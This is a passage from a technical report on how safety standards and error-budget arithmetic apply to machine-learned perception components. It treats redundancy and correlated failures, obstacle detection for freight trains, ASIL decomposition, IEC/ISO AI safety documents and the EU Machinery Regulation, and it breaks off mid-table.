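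$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

with the new one. For values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.5. Bansal and colleagues reply that this case lies outside the guarantee of either design, because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway.

How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. In the tested system, one end-to-end network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data. Neither output feeds into the other, but low sun could still make both wrong. To calculate a PFH for the monitor, an engineer would have to estimate how often that happens and add the frequency of sensor failures and of missed obstacles that are moving or too low for the laser.

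### Channels that share the budget

Designers who have no simple monitor can use several channels that each perform the full detection task, and stop the machine when any of them detects a person. Two channels that each fail in 10⁻² of demands then fail together in 10⁻⁴ of demands, provided their failures are independent. Suppose instead that a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables both. The joint failure probability becomes

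$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the probability that both channels fail is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, about eleven times the value for independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from common causes, so adding a third channel subject to the same causes would hardly help.

If the robot's two channels fail independently, each can miss one approach in about 2,800 and the robot still meets its target. Testers could check either channel with about 10,000 approaches. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, each channel can miss only one approach in about 800,000. The second channel then loosens the target by a factor of 10 instead of about 2,800.

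Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the overlap as a correlation $\rho$ between the channels' failures, which gives approximately

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

For rare failures, $\rho$ plays the same role as $\beta$. It also limits coverage, because when one network misses something, the other misses it too with probability at least $\rho$. A correlation of 0.6 therefore means the second network catches at most 40 per cent of the first one's misses.

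### How often networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured this correlation for pairs of small image classifiers that either recognised handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset or classified photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Differences between the two networks | Correlation of errors, letters | Correlation of errors, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from chance in training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
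| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Architecture, training images and method of setting the initial weights | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Using a different architecture made practically no difference, while using separate training images helped somewhat. On the letters, the most diverse networks were each wrong in about 10.4 per cent of cases. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, which implies that both would be wrong in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1.1 per cent if the errors were independent.

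The overlap was greatest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. For the most diverse pairs, the correlation was practically 1 in the most confident group and about 0.25 in the least confident. Confident networks make few errors, so the high value depends on few images, and some of those may be mislabeled. Still, confident errors matter because a check on the model's own uncertainty cannot catch them.

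Training can make two networks' errors less correlated, but it can also make the networks less accurate. Gottschalk and colleagues penalised each network for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the error correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5 per cent. A severe penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent.

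Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. All five were wrong in about 3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. Cameras, radar and laser sensors differ more than five views of a digit, so their errors may overlap less, but the experiment did not include them.

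These networks erred on 9 to 34 per cent of images, so their correlations may not carry over to a detector that misses one person in thousands. Results from language models suggest that the errors of better models could overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer in 42 per cent of cases on one public leaderboard and 60 per cent on another. The more accurate models agreed more in their errors, as did models from the same developer. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models had pairwise correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 on 500 calculation problems, similar to those of the image classifiers.

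The benefit of redundancy also depends on the rule for combining the channels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a legal adviser cannot tell which one. A robot does not need to know which channel is right if it stops whenever any channel detects a person, though it will then also stop for every channel's false alarms.

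Someone also has to demonstrate the correlation, whatever its true value. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion images, while separate tests of two independent networks need only 52 million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the 52 million to 37 billion. They also calculated that proving a low enough correlation takes about as many images as the direct test. Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle for independently written programs.

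### Obstacle detection for freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply redundancy to obstacle detection on freight trains that run without staff on ordinary, unfenced track at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The dangerous failure is reporting the track clear when an obstacle is on it. They adopt a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour (SIL 3), arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

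Each detection module has two cameras and two channels. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, although both could instead use neural networks that are trained differently. A voter signals an obstacle as soon as either channel detects one, and passes on the shorter distance if their estimates differ. It also reports a fault if the channels disagree for long. The full system has three such modules, and the train continues only while all three report a clear track, an arrangement Gleirscher and colleagues call three-out-of-three. The train can therefore hit an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

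To calculate the risk, they built a fault tree for one module and translated it into a Markov model, leaving the channels' error probabilities as variables. A model-checking program then derived the probability of a false "clear" signal as a function of those variables. Faults in sensors and voters hardly affected the result, which is approximately the product of the two error probabilities. They assumed an error probability of 0.04 for each channel, since published results suggest that neither type of channel can currently get below 0.02. The probability that one module fails on demand is then 0.04² = 0.0016.

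They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded camera data, twice a day. A single module would fail dangerously 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, over a thousand times the target. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.) For three independent modules the rate is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

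This is almost 300 times better than the target, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. The next table shows how much the result depends on the channels failing independently. The rows with common causes are additional calculations with the same inputs.

| Assumption | Probability that all six channels miss | Dangerous failures per hour | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels independent | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 |
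| One in 33,000 of a channel's misses affects all six | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| A tenth of a module's failures affects all three modules | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 |
| A tenth of a channel's misses affects all six | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,300 |

All six channels work from camera images of the same stretch of track, so a dark object on dark ballast at dusk could easily be hard for all of them to detect. Gleirscher and colleagues recognise bad weather as a common cause of failure, but expect at least one channel in a module to detect fog or snow and stop the train.

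For the remaining errors, the paper proposes a statistical test of independence. An algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two channels' pixel patterns are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this test, and passing it would be weak evidence of independence, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a low, dark object. A test on a few thousand images also cannot rule out that one in every 33,000 misses is common to all channels. Ruling that out at 95 per cent confidence takes about 2.5 million encounters with obstacles, which would take one train about 3,400 years, as long as a direct test of SIL 3. Supporting the error probability of 0.04 for a single channel takes only 74 obstacles without a miss.

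Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a method for estimating that error probability. They divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes, such that any image can change gradually into another of its class without altering the network's answer. Testers then draw random obstacle images until every class has occurred at least once, which is known as the coupon collector's problem. With 20 equally common classes, this takes 72 draws on average. The testers then assume a frequency for a further type of obstacle that the network always misses, and calculate how many draws would probably have revealed it. If no such type appears in that many draws, they conclude with the chosen confidence that none exists at that frequency.

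Testers can use the classes to check whether a test has covered everything the network treats as an obstacle, which they cannot do with a count of images alone. The classes do not make rare types easier to find. If an obstacle type accounts for one encounter in a thousand, it still takes 2,995 random draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, as under the zero-failure rule.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the idea further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They derive the classes from a mathematical analysis of the network and use them in a test that gives an upper confidence limit on the residual error probability. They argue that a comprehensive test has to take the network's internal structure into account, and again conclude that a system with several fused detectors can meet the SIL 3 rate.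 An upper limit for each network replaces an assumed 0.04 with evidence, but it does not by itself limit how often several networks miss the same obstacle.

The design also causes needless stops, because a false alarm in any channel stops the train. If each channel raised one false alarm a month, independently of the others, these stops would happen about every five days.

### ASIL decomposition

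Part 9 of ISO 26262 gives road-vehicle engineers a formal rule, called ASIL decomposition, for dividing a safety requirement between redundant elements. They can replace an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B requirements, with one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, or with one at ASIL D and one at QM (ordinary quality management without special safety measures). The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself. Decomposition relaxes the development measures but not the numerical targets for hardware failures.

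Applying this rule to a learned channel is most justified when the channel is assigned QM. A conventional monitor then holds the full ASIL, as in Morikawa and Matsubara's first concept, and nobody has to show that the model satisfies development measures written for conventional software. However, the monitor has to fulfil the requirement on its own. A laser monitor that detects only stationary obstacles cannot do so if the requirement includes crossing pedestrians.

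Morikawa and Matsubara also consider sharing the requirement among learned components. ISO 26262 treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because it is so unlikely. The two authors suggest that simultaneous wrong outputs from three or more learned components might also count as safe, if the components work independently and the probability of failure does not rise much. They would require different inputs or different models, training data and development teams, and a safety mechanism in each component to detect that component's faults.

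The analogy with hardware is weak because models make errors much more often than hardware fails. If three independent channels each miss 4 per cent of obstacles, all three will miss about one obstacle in 16,000, and the measured correlations suggest that real channels would do far worse. Morikawa and Matsubara doubt that learned components can achieve failure rates as low as those of hardware. They add that each redundant component may still need measures against systematic failures at the original ASIL, since decomposition is the only way they know to lower the ASIL.

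Decomposition therefore seems hard to justify at present for two learned channels. It requires sufficient independence, which Gottschalk and colleagues failed to find even between networks with different architectures and training data. The case for independence is stronger when a learned camera channel is paired with a conventional laser channel, because the two sense the scene in different ways. But if each channel is assigned ASIL B, the developers still have to show that the learned model meets that level's development measures.

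## Learned components in industrial, machinery and rail standards

Assessors normally judge a safety function against a published standard, so the robot's designers also need to know how those standards apply to trained models. Committees wrote most of them with conventional software in mind. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI, TR 5469, titled *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*. They are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to build on it. The table covers these documents and the main ones for railways and machinery.

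| Document | Learned component in a safety function | What a stricter level changes | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | One entry on AI, of disputed scope | The failure limit for the function and the measures for its software | On anyone who claims to follow it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Possible under conditions, if training ends before use | No levels of its own | No, guidance only |
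| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in preparation) | Within its scope | Relies on existing safety standards | Part 1 is to contain requirements |
| EN 50716 (railway software) | Neutral entry for the lowest category | Measures | On anyone who claims to follow it |
| ISO 13849-1 (machinery) | No specific rules | The failure limit and the measures | On anyone who claims to follow it |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Possible, with an outside assessment for some components | No levels of its own | Yes, by law |

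### The AI entry in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508, on software, lists techniques in tables with a recommendation for each SIL. Table A.2, on software architecture, includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and advises against it at higher levels. Developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they record their reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

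Whether the entry covers trained models is disputed. Analog Devices treats it as guidance on AI in general, which would count against a person detector at SIL 2. But the entry's title mentions only fault correction, and the neighbouring entries in the table are techniques such as retrying a failed operation or returning to an earlier state. Part 7 of the standard describes AI that predicts and corrects faults using rules derived from the specification. This fits the rule-based AI of earlier decades, which Ladkin thinks engineers can mostly verify with standard methods, unlike trained models.

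The narrower reading seems more convincing. ISO and IEC also write in TR 5469 that mature functional-safety standards do not currently cover AI, except for some that forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Even under the narrower reading, the robot's detector still has to satisfy the other software tables. An annex to TR 5469 goes through these tables entry by entry. Most techniques apply to the libraries that run a network much as they do to other software. Coding standards are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system. Developers also have to trace each safety requirement into the software, but a requirement to detect all pedestrians does not specify, for example, whether the training data must include people in wheelchairs.

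Some measures can be applied to a network but are much less useful there. IEC 61508 highly recommends that tests run every statement of a program at SIL 2 and above, and every branch at SIL 3 and above. A network typically performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with hardly any branches, so a single photograph of an empty floor may run almost the whole program. Developers could therefore meet the coverage target without learning whether the network can detect a person.

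TR 5469 describes the entry on fault correction as under review for future editions of Part 3. Until the committee replaces the entry, developers and assessors have to agree among themselves how to treat a trained model.

### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by how the AI can affect the safety function (the usage level) and by how well developers can demonstrate the properties that safety requires. The robot examples in this table are illustrative.

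| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make automated decisions | A detector that stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, cannot make automated decisions | A model that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model that writes part of the stopping program |
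| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A model that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but may affect it indirectly | A model that slows the arm early, so that the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | No effect on the safety function because of sufficient separation | A model that counts finished parts on a separate computer |

The second answer is a technology class. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI entirely under existing safety standards, as with a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer has chosen. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce risk as far as necessary. In Class III, no such methods are known. One system may contain components of different classes. For example, the libraries that run a neural network can be Class I while the network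 itself is Class II or III.

For Class II, developers must compile an appropriate set of requirements at every usage level from A1 to C. For Class III, ISO and IEC know of no adequate set at these levels. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. A model may continue learning in service only at level D.

The scheme helps determine how much of a design needs scrutiny. If the robot's scanner meets SIL 2 by itself and the camera model only slows the arm, the model is at level C. If the designers later let the model cancel a stop when it recognises a pallet, the model moves to A1, even though its parameters have not changed.

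The classes are less useful, because a developer has to solve the main problem before assigning one. The robot's detector belongs to Class II only if some method can show the necessary risk reduction. A direct test requires 24 million approaches beside the busy walkway, but only 60,000 in the closed cell. The same network could count as Class II in the cell and Class III by the walkway, unless its developers find other evidence. ISO and IEC acknowledge that the additional methods vary in effectiveness between applications, but they do not make the class depend on the SIL or the demand rate.

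### The three-stage model

For Class II components, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from that data and human knowledge, and processing new inputs to produce an output. Developers choose desirable properties for each stage, such as robustness. They break each property into topics, select methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. The criteria may include thresholds, such as a limit on the model's estimated uncertainty.

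An overall argument then has to show that these criteria are consistent with a general principle for acceptable risk. TR 5469 names several such principles. ALARP requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. GAMAB, from French railway practice, requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. MEM compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

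The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle could give the argument a numerical risk limit. Railway engineers commonly use it to limit the added risk of death to 10⁻⁵ per person per year. For a worker who spends 2,000 hours a year near the robot, that is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The three-stage model contains no formula for turning this limit into a miss rate for the detector.

One worked example, which closely resembles the robot, is a driverless vehicle that carries materials through a warehouse. A neural network turns the vehicle's camera images into a depth image, in which each pixel represents a distance. Conventional software converts this into a three-dimensional view, checks for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. The network is at usage level A1, and the example classifies it as Class II.

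To verify the network, the developers define what counts as a correct output and measure performance for pixels, images, sequences and the whole dataset. They map the results to existing sensor standards, including IEC TS 62998-1, whose probability limits for sensors could supply a target. They also decide in advance when testing will stop. The example gives no permitted miss rate or test size, so it shows how to organise the evidence but not that any network meets a SIL.

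### Test sizes without fixed thresholds

TR 5469 supports deriving a miss rate, a number of tests or a perturbation size for each SIL, but it has no table that assigns these values. It states that the required level of safety does not depend on whether a system uses AI, so the robot's detector must meet the same level as one without a trained model. Where absolute proof is impossible, developers derive acceptable failure rates from the goals for the whole system. For a function that detects people, they set the size and coverage of the test database from the target failure rate and a confidence interval.

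The annex of TR 5469 that interprets the tables of IEC 61508 also allows probabilistic testing for learned components. Developers first define a target probability and then a test set to measure the actual probability. This approach is compatible with the zero-failure rule and with Annex D of IEC 61508-7. The report gives 95 per cent as an example of a confidence level but does not prescribe one.

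It also asks four questions about the test data, which for the robot might be as follows:

- Do the data include every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis, such as a person crouching behind a pallet?
- Do they cover the reasonable variations of that situation, such as different clothing and light?
- Are they large and diverse enough for each situation?
- Does the detector give stable results when the image changes in expected ways?

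Another annex, which draws mainly on an earlier guideline, comes closer to a scale of requirements. It divides the measures into three tiers, each of which includes the ones below it.

| Topic | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Some data for each major risk factor | Every pair of relevant conditions | A rule set for each risk, such as every group of three conditions |
| Diversity | Check the sources for bias | Compare the data with the estimated frequency of each condition | Look for hidden correlations in the data |
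| Robustness | Cross-validation and similar training methods | Training and testing on misleading inputs | Formal checks, including the largest change that leaves the answer the same |

The tiers have no assigned SILs. They determine how much work developers must do, but don't set a failure rate. Suppose testers describe an approach by three lighting conditions, four postures, four directions and five types of clothing. There are 240 combinations, but 20 well-chosen approaches can include every pair of conditions, and covering every group of three takes at least 80. Such a test can reveal that the model fails on crouching people in dark clothes, but 80 successes would show only that the miss rate is below about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is too weak to support a limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

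ISO and IEC suggest including rare but serious events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency, which could distort a failure probability. Suppose people crouch against a bright window in one out of 100,000 approaches and the model misses 1.25 per cent of them. If testers raise that share to one in 100, these misses contribute 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ to the measured miss rate, a thousand times their real contribution. Testers therefore have to weight the results by real frequencies, as in importance sampling, before comparing them with the budget.

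The advice on redundant networks is more doubtful. TR 5469 recommends basing the argument on verification and validation, with simulations that show that the networks have no common causes of failure. The freight train meets its target only if all six channels miss the same obstacle in at most about one encounter in 830,000, and demonstrating this takes about 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss. A simulator could generate that many, but its images would have to reproduce the real-world conditions that cause all six channels to miss an obstacle at once.

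### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin had doubts about the project before the text was published. In *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, Ladkin (2022) recalls that people working on the draft had considered it almost ready a year earlier. He was not convinced that many of them understood machine learning, and wrote a note about it in April 2021.

In a 2024 paper, Ladkin criticises how TR 5469 describes an AI system. In the wording he quotes, a model contains the knowledge and an algorithm uses it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm queries. The algorithm is then ordinary software with no safety role of its own, and developers can often handle it under IEC 61508.

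Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive flight control. In 1989 an airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew steered it by varying the thrust of the engines. NASA later developed a system that made this easier. The pilots of an MD-11 used their normal controls, and a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands. The network is part of the controller rather than a tool queried for predictions, so a wrong output can directly change the aircraft's movement. He concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

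His objection to the wording applies only partly to the published text, which describes AI as a combination of a model and its parameters. The parameters hold what the system has learned, and the model uses them to compute an output from the input. A neural flight controller fits this description, since its weights are the parameters. The published text also defines "AI model", although Ladkin writes that the terms "model" and "algorithm" are undefined.

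His conclusion still holds for the MD-11 because the network continued to adapt during flight, although he does not give this reason. The classification table restricts AI inside a safety function to learning during development, so it has no suitable row for such a controller.

For systems that do query a model, Ladkin proposes the simpler approach of identifying which queries may contribute to a hazard and then arguing that the model's answers to them are accurate. For the robot, the query is whether a person is within reach. Ladkin does not say how to express this accuracy as a risk, which the error budget and the miss rate are meant to do.

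### The planned specification TS 22440

Spriggs (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, reproduces Ladkin's account of the successor to TR 5469. A proposal for a specification with requirements circulated around 2023. The head of the responsible IEC group also leads the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508, which should help keep the two documents consistent. Ladkin complains that only one or two of the people he knows in this work had any experience with AI before it began.

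The specification has three parts. The project entry for Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists its title as "Requirements" and its registration date as May 2024. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A committee draft is an early version sent to national bodies for comment, so its contents can still change.

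BSI notes that the scope is the same as that of TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. According to the abstract of *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, users should apply Part 3 together with the relevant functional-safety standards. This suggests that the SIL and its failure limit will still come from IEC 61508 or a sector standard. For the robot, the most useful addition would be a rule for converting that limit into a test, taking into account the demand rate and the dependence between images.

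A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, but requirements in TS 22440 would still change the assessor's position. Developers who claim to meet it would have to satisfy each requirement that applies to them, whereas those who follow TR 5469 can depart from any of its advice.

Even guidance in IEC documents may carry some weight in court. Ladkin observes that courts and other outside organisations treat these documents as evidence of good professional practice and pay little attention to whether a clause is a requirement or only advice.

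### A safety integrity level for AI

In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Diemert, Millet and colleagues propose a separate scale for AI components, the "AI-SIL". It combines the SIL that the safety analysis has assigned with the complexity of the component's task. They judge complexity by input entropy (how varied and unpredictable the inputs are) and by the non-determinism of the outputs. Developers use the AI-SIL to select measures for development and verification.

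The proposal addresses a weakness of the existing tables, which would assign the same measures to two SIL 2 detectors even if one works in constant light and the other outdoors. The outdoor detector's inputs vary more and its developers have more opportunities to overlook something, so it makes sense to require more work from them.

However, an AI-SIL adjusts the rigour of development without changing the permitted failure rate, so it cannot replace an error budget. If the robot beside the walkway and the one in the closed cell use the same camera in equally varied light, their tasks may be equally complex, but the detector beside the walkway has to be 400 times more reliable per approach. Developers could use the AI-SIL to choose their methods and the error budget to decide how low a failure rate the tests must demonstrate.

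In a 2019 German proposal, Putzer took the opposite approach and suggested a quantity called λ<sub>AI</sub>, similar to the hazard rate in functional safety. Such a rate could go directly into a fault tree, but Putzer did not define it precisely enough for testers to measure it.

### Railway software

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, lists development techniques by level, much as Part 3 of IEC 61508 does. IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence only for fault correction, but EN 50716 lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" without that limit, so its entry clearly covers a trained obstacle detector.

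For Basic Integrity, the category below SIL 1, the entry is a dash, meaning the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it. iTeh's *Railway Applications* describes a 2026 draft amendment intended to clarify the entry. The amendment would state that the table mainly concerns the software architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. A railway company would then have a clearer basis for using a model to suggest test cases, but would still need to follow the rules for tools.

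The amendment would also acknowledge AI's potential outside safety-critical areas, give examples, and encourage developers to explore AI only where this is safe. These plans offer little to the developers of the freight train's obstacle detector, which needs SIL 3. The examples would not help them determine what error probability each camera channel may have.

### Machinery standards and the EU regulation

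The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 has no specific rules for trained models. The robot's detector at PL d is therefore subject to the same limit as any other part of the function, but the standard contains no miss rate, test size or training-data requirement for checking whether the detector meets that limit.

The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) explains how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, but only for applications that act within specific limits. In the United States, ANSI's technical report *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) covers AI used for machine safety. It is also meant to help safety engineers, who know the machine's hazards, and data scientists, who know the model's limits, understand each other.

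Unlike the standards, the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is law. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, which has no specific provisions on machine learning. A 2023 correction to the regulation set its general application date at 20 January 2027.

Under the regulation, manufacturers of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" cannot certify these components alone, even if they follow a recognised standard. They must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for such assessments. The same applies to machinery with a built-in system of this kind, but the notified body then assesses only that system.

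Whether this includes the robot's detector, whose parameters stay fixed after training, is debatable. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes a component that changes its own behaviour in service. On a broader reading, training counts as the evolution, so a trained model would qualify even after its parameters are frozen. The narrow reading would exempt many image-recognition models from mandatory outside assessment, although they can miss people for reasons that nobody anticipated. A cautious manufacturer would consult a notified body before the choice of reading affects the design or the delivery date.

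The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time.

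Such machines must also record data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year. The records would help investigators after an accident, but they are not enough to measure the miss rate, because a system that misses a person may record that nobody was there.

None of these duties specifies how often the detector may fail. The notified body can use the PL d limit from ISO 13849-1, but it has to judge whether the manufacturer's error budget, test cases and confidence level are adequate. Under a type examination, the notified body approves a representative example, and later changes that may affect safety need further approval. A robot maker who retrains the detector every year would therefore have to plan for an assessment as well as a test each year.

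## Learned components in road-vehicle and aviation standards

Car makers and aircraft builders also assign levels, but neither an ASIL nor a DAL contains a failure limit that engineers can divide by the demand rate. Developers of learned components in either sector therefore need another source for the number their tests must support.

### ISO 26262 and its software measures

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and whether the driver or others could still avoid that harm. These three ratings determine the ASIL.

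Random hardware failures must cause fewer than 10⁻⁸ safety goal violations per hour at ASIL D and fewer than 10⁻⁷ at ASIL C. The 10⁻⁷ limit is only a recommendation at ASIL B, and ASIL A has no target. Software faults are systematic and have no such rate, so for software the ASIL determines only how rigorously developers have to work.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes ISO 26262 as resting on the principle that if development is rigorous enough, the remaining risk from software failures is acceptable. The paper counts 83 software methods in the standard, such as coding guidelines, inspections and types of test. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) determines how strongly the standard recommends each one. The standard does not require developers to measure how often the finished software is wrong.

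Salay and Czarnecki examined each software requirement and found two main obstacles to applying them to trained models. The first is that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, and the second is that reviewers can't read a neural network the way they read a program. They calculated how many of the recommended methods each obstacle leaves usable, counting highly recommended methods double.

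| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remain usable. These shares are almost the same at every ASIL, although a higher ASIL calls for more methods.

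Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers first check whether they need machine learning. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres". If the car only has to avoid whatever is in front of it, the obstacle requirement is enough.

Where learning is unavoidable, they suggest a partial specification and explicit requirements for the data. A partial specification might state that an object more than eight feet tall is not a pedestrian, or that moving a pedestrian sideways in the image must not change the answer. Such rules help developers find faults, but a model could satisfy both and still miss one pedestrian in ten.

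### Wrong outputs without a fault

A car's neural network can fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun even when the camera and processor work and the software executes the network correctly. ISO 26262 does not cover this failure because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), treats it as an insufficiency of the function itself. The low sun is a triggering condition, meaning a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

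*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines the process. Engineers identify hazardous behaviour and its triggering conditions, and change the function if the risk is too high. They then verify that the function copes with known hazardous scenarios. Finally, they validate it by looking for unknown scenarios, and estimate how likely the remaining ones are to cause harm.

The validation needs a stopping point, which developers derive from an acceptance criterion such as a maximum rate of injuries. They can base this criterion on accident statistics for human drivers. If $A$ is the accepted rate of injuries, the hazardous behaviour may occur at a rate of at most

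$$R = \frac{A}{P_{\text{exposed}} \times P_{\text{not avoided}} \times P_{\text{injury}}}$$

The three probabilities measure how often the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can do harm, how often the people involved then fail to avoid a collision, and how often the collision injures someone.

For example, the developers of an emergency brake might accept 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour from needless stops. If another vehicle follows closely for 5 per cent of the driving time, its driver fails to react in time in 10 per cent of such cases, and 20 per cent of the collisions injure someone, a needless stop has a 0.001 probability (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20) of injuring someone. The car may therefore brake needlessly at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires about 300,000 hours of driving without a needless stop. At an average of 50 kilometres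 per hour, the validation target is 15 million kilometres.

A fleet of a thousand cars could complete the 300,000 hours of driving in 300 hours each. If the developers counted injuries directly, they would need 300 million hours. This thousandfold reduction comes entirely from the three probabilities, so the evidence for them needs to be as good as the evidence from the driving. If drivers behind the car fail to react twice as often as assumed, the target doubles to 600,000 hours.

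ISO 21448 leaves the acceptance criterion and the resulting target to the manufacturer. The ASIL is not part of the target's calculation. The target applies to the whole vehicle function, so developers have to translate it into a requirement for the network.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The publicly available specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), connects the two older standards and applies them to AI systems in vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address insufficiencies. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve engine performance.

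The document adds a safety life cycle for AI, a model of how errors arise, and methods for deriving requirements, managing datasets and monitoring the system in service. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. It does not explicitly include the technology classes and usage levels of TR 5469, but it does include many of the underlying ideas.

ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable. Developers instead build a safety case, or "assurance argument", for each project. They have to justify their safety requirements for the AI system and give every test case a pass criterion, but they choose its value themselves.

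### From missed stop signs to a model metric

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), from BSI, illustrates such an argument with a self-driving car whose camera has to detect stop signs. The derivation starts at the vehicle level and ends with a single score for the model.

| Step | Value in the example | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles | None given | Safety analysis |
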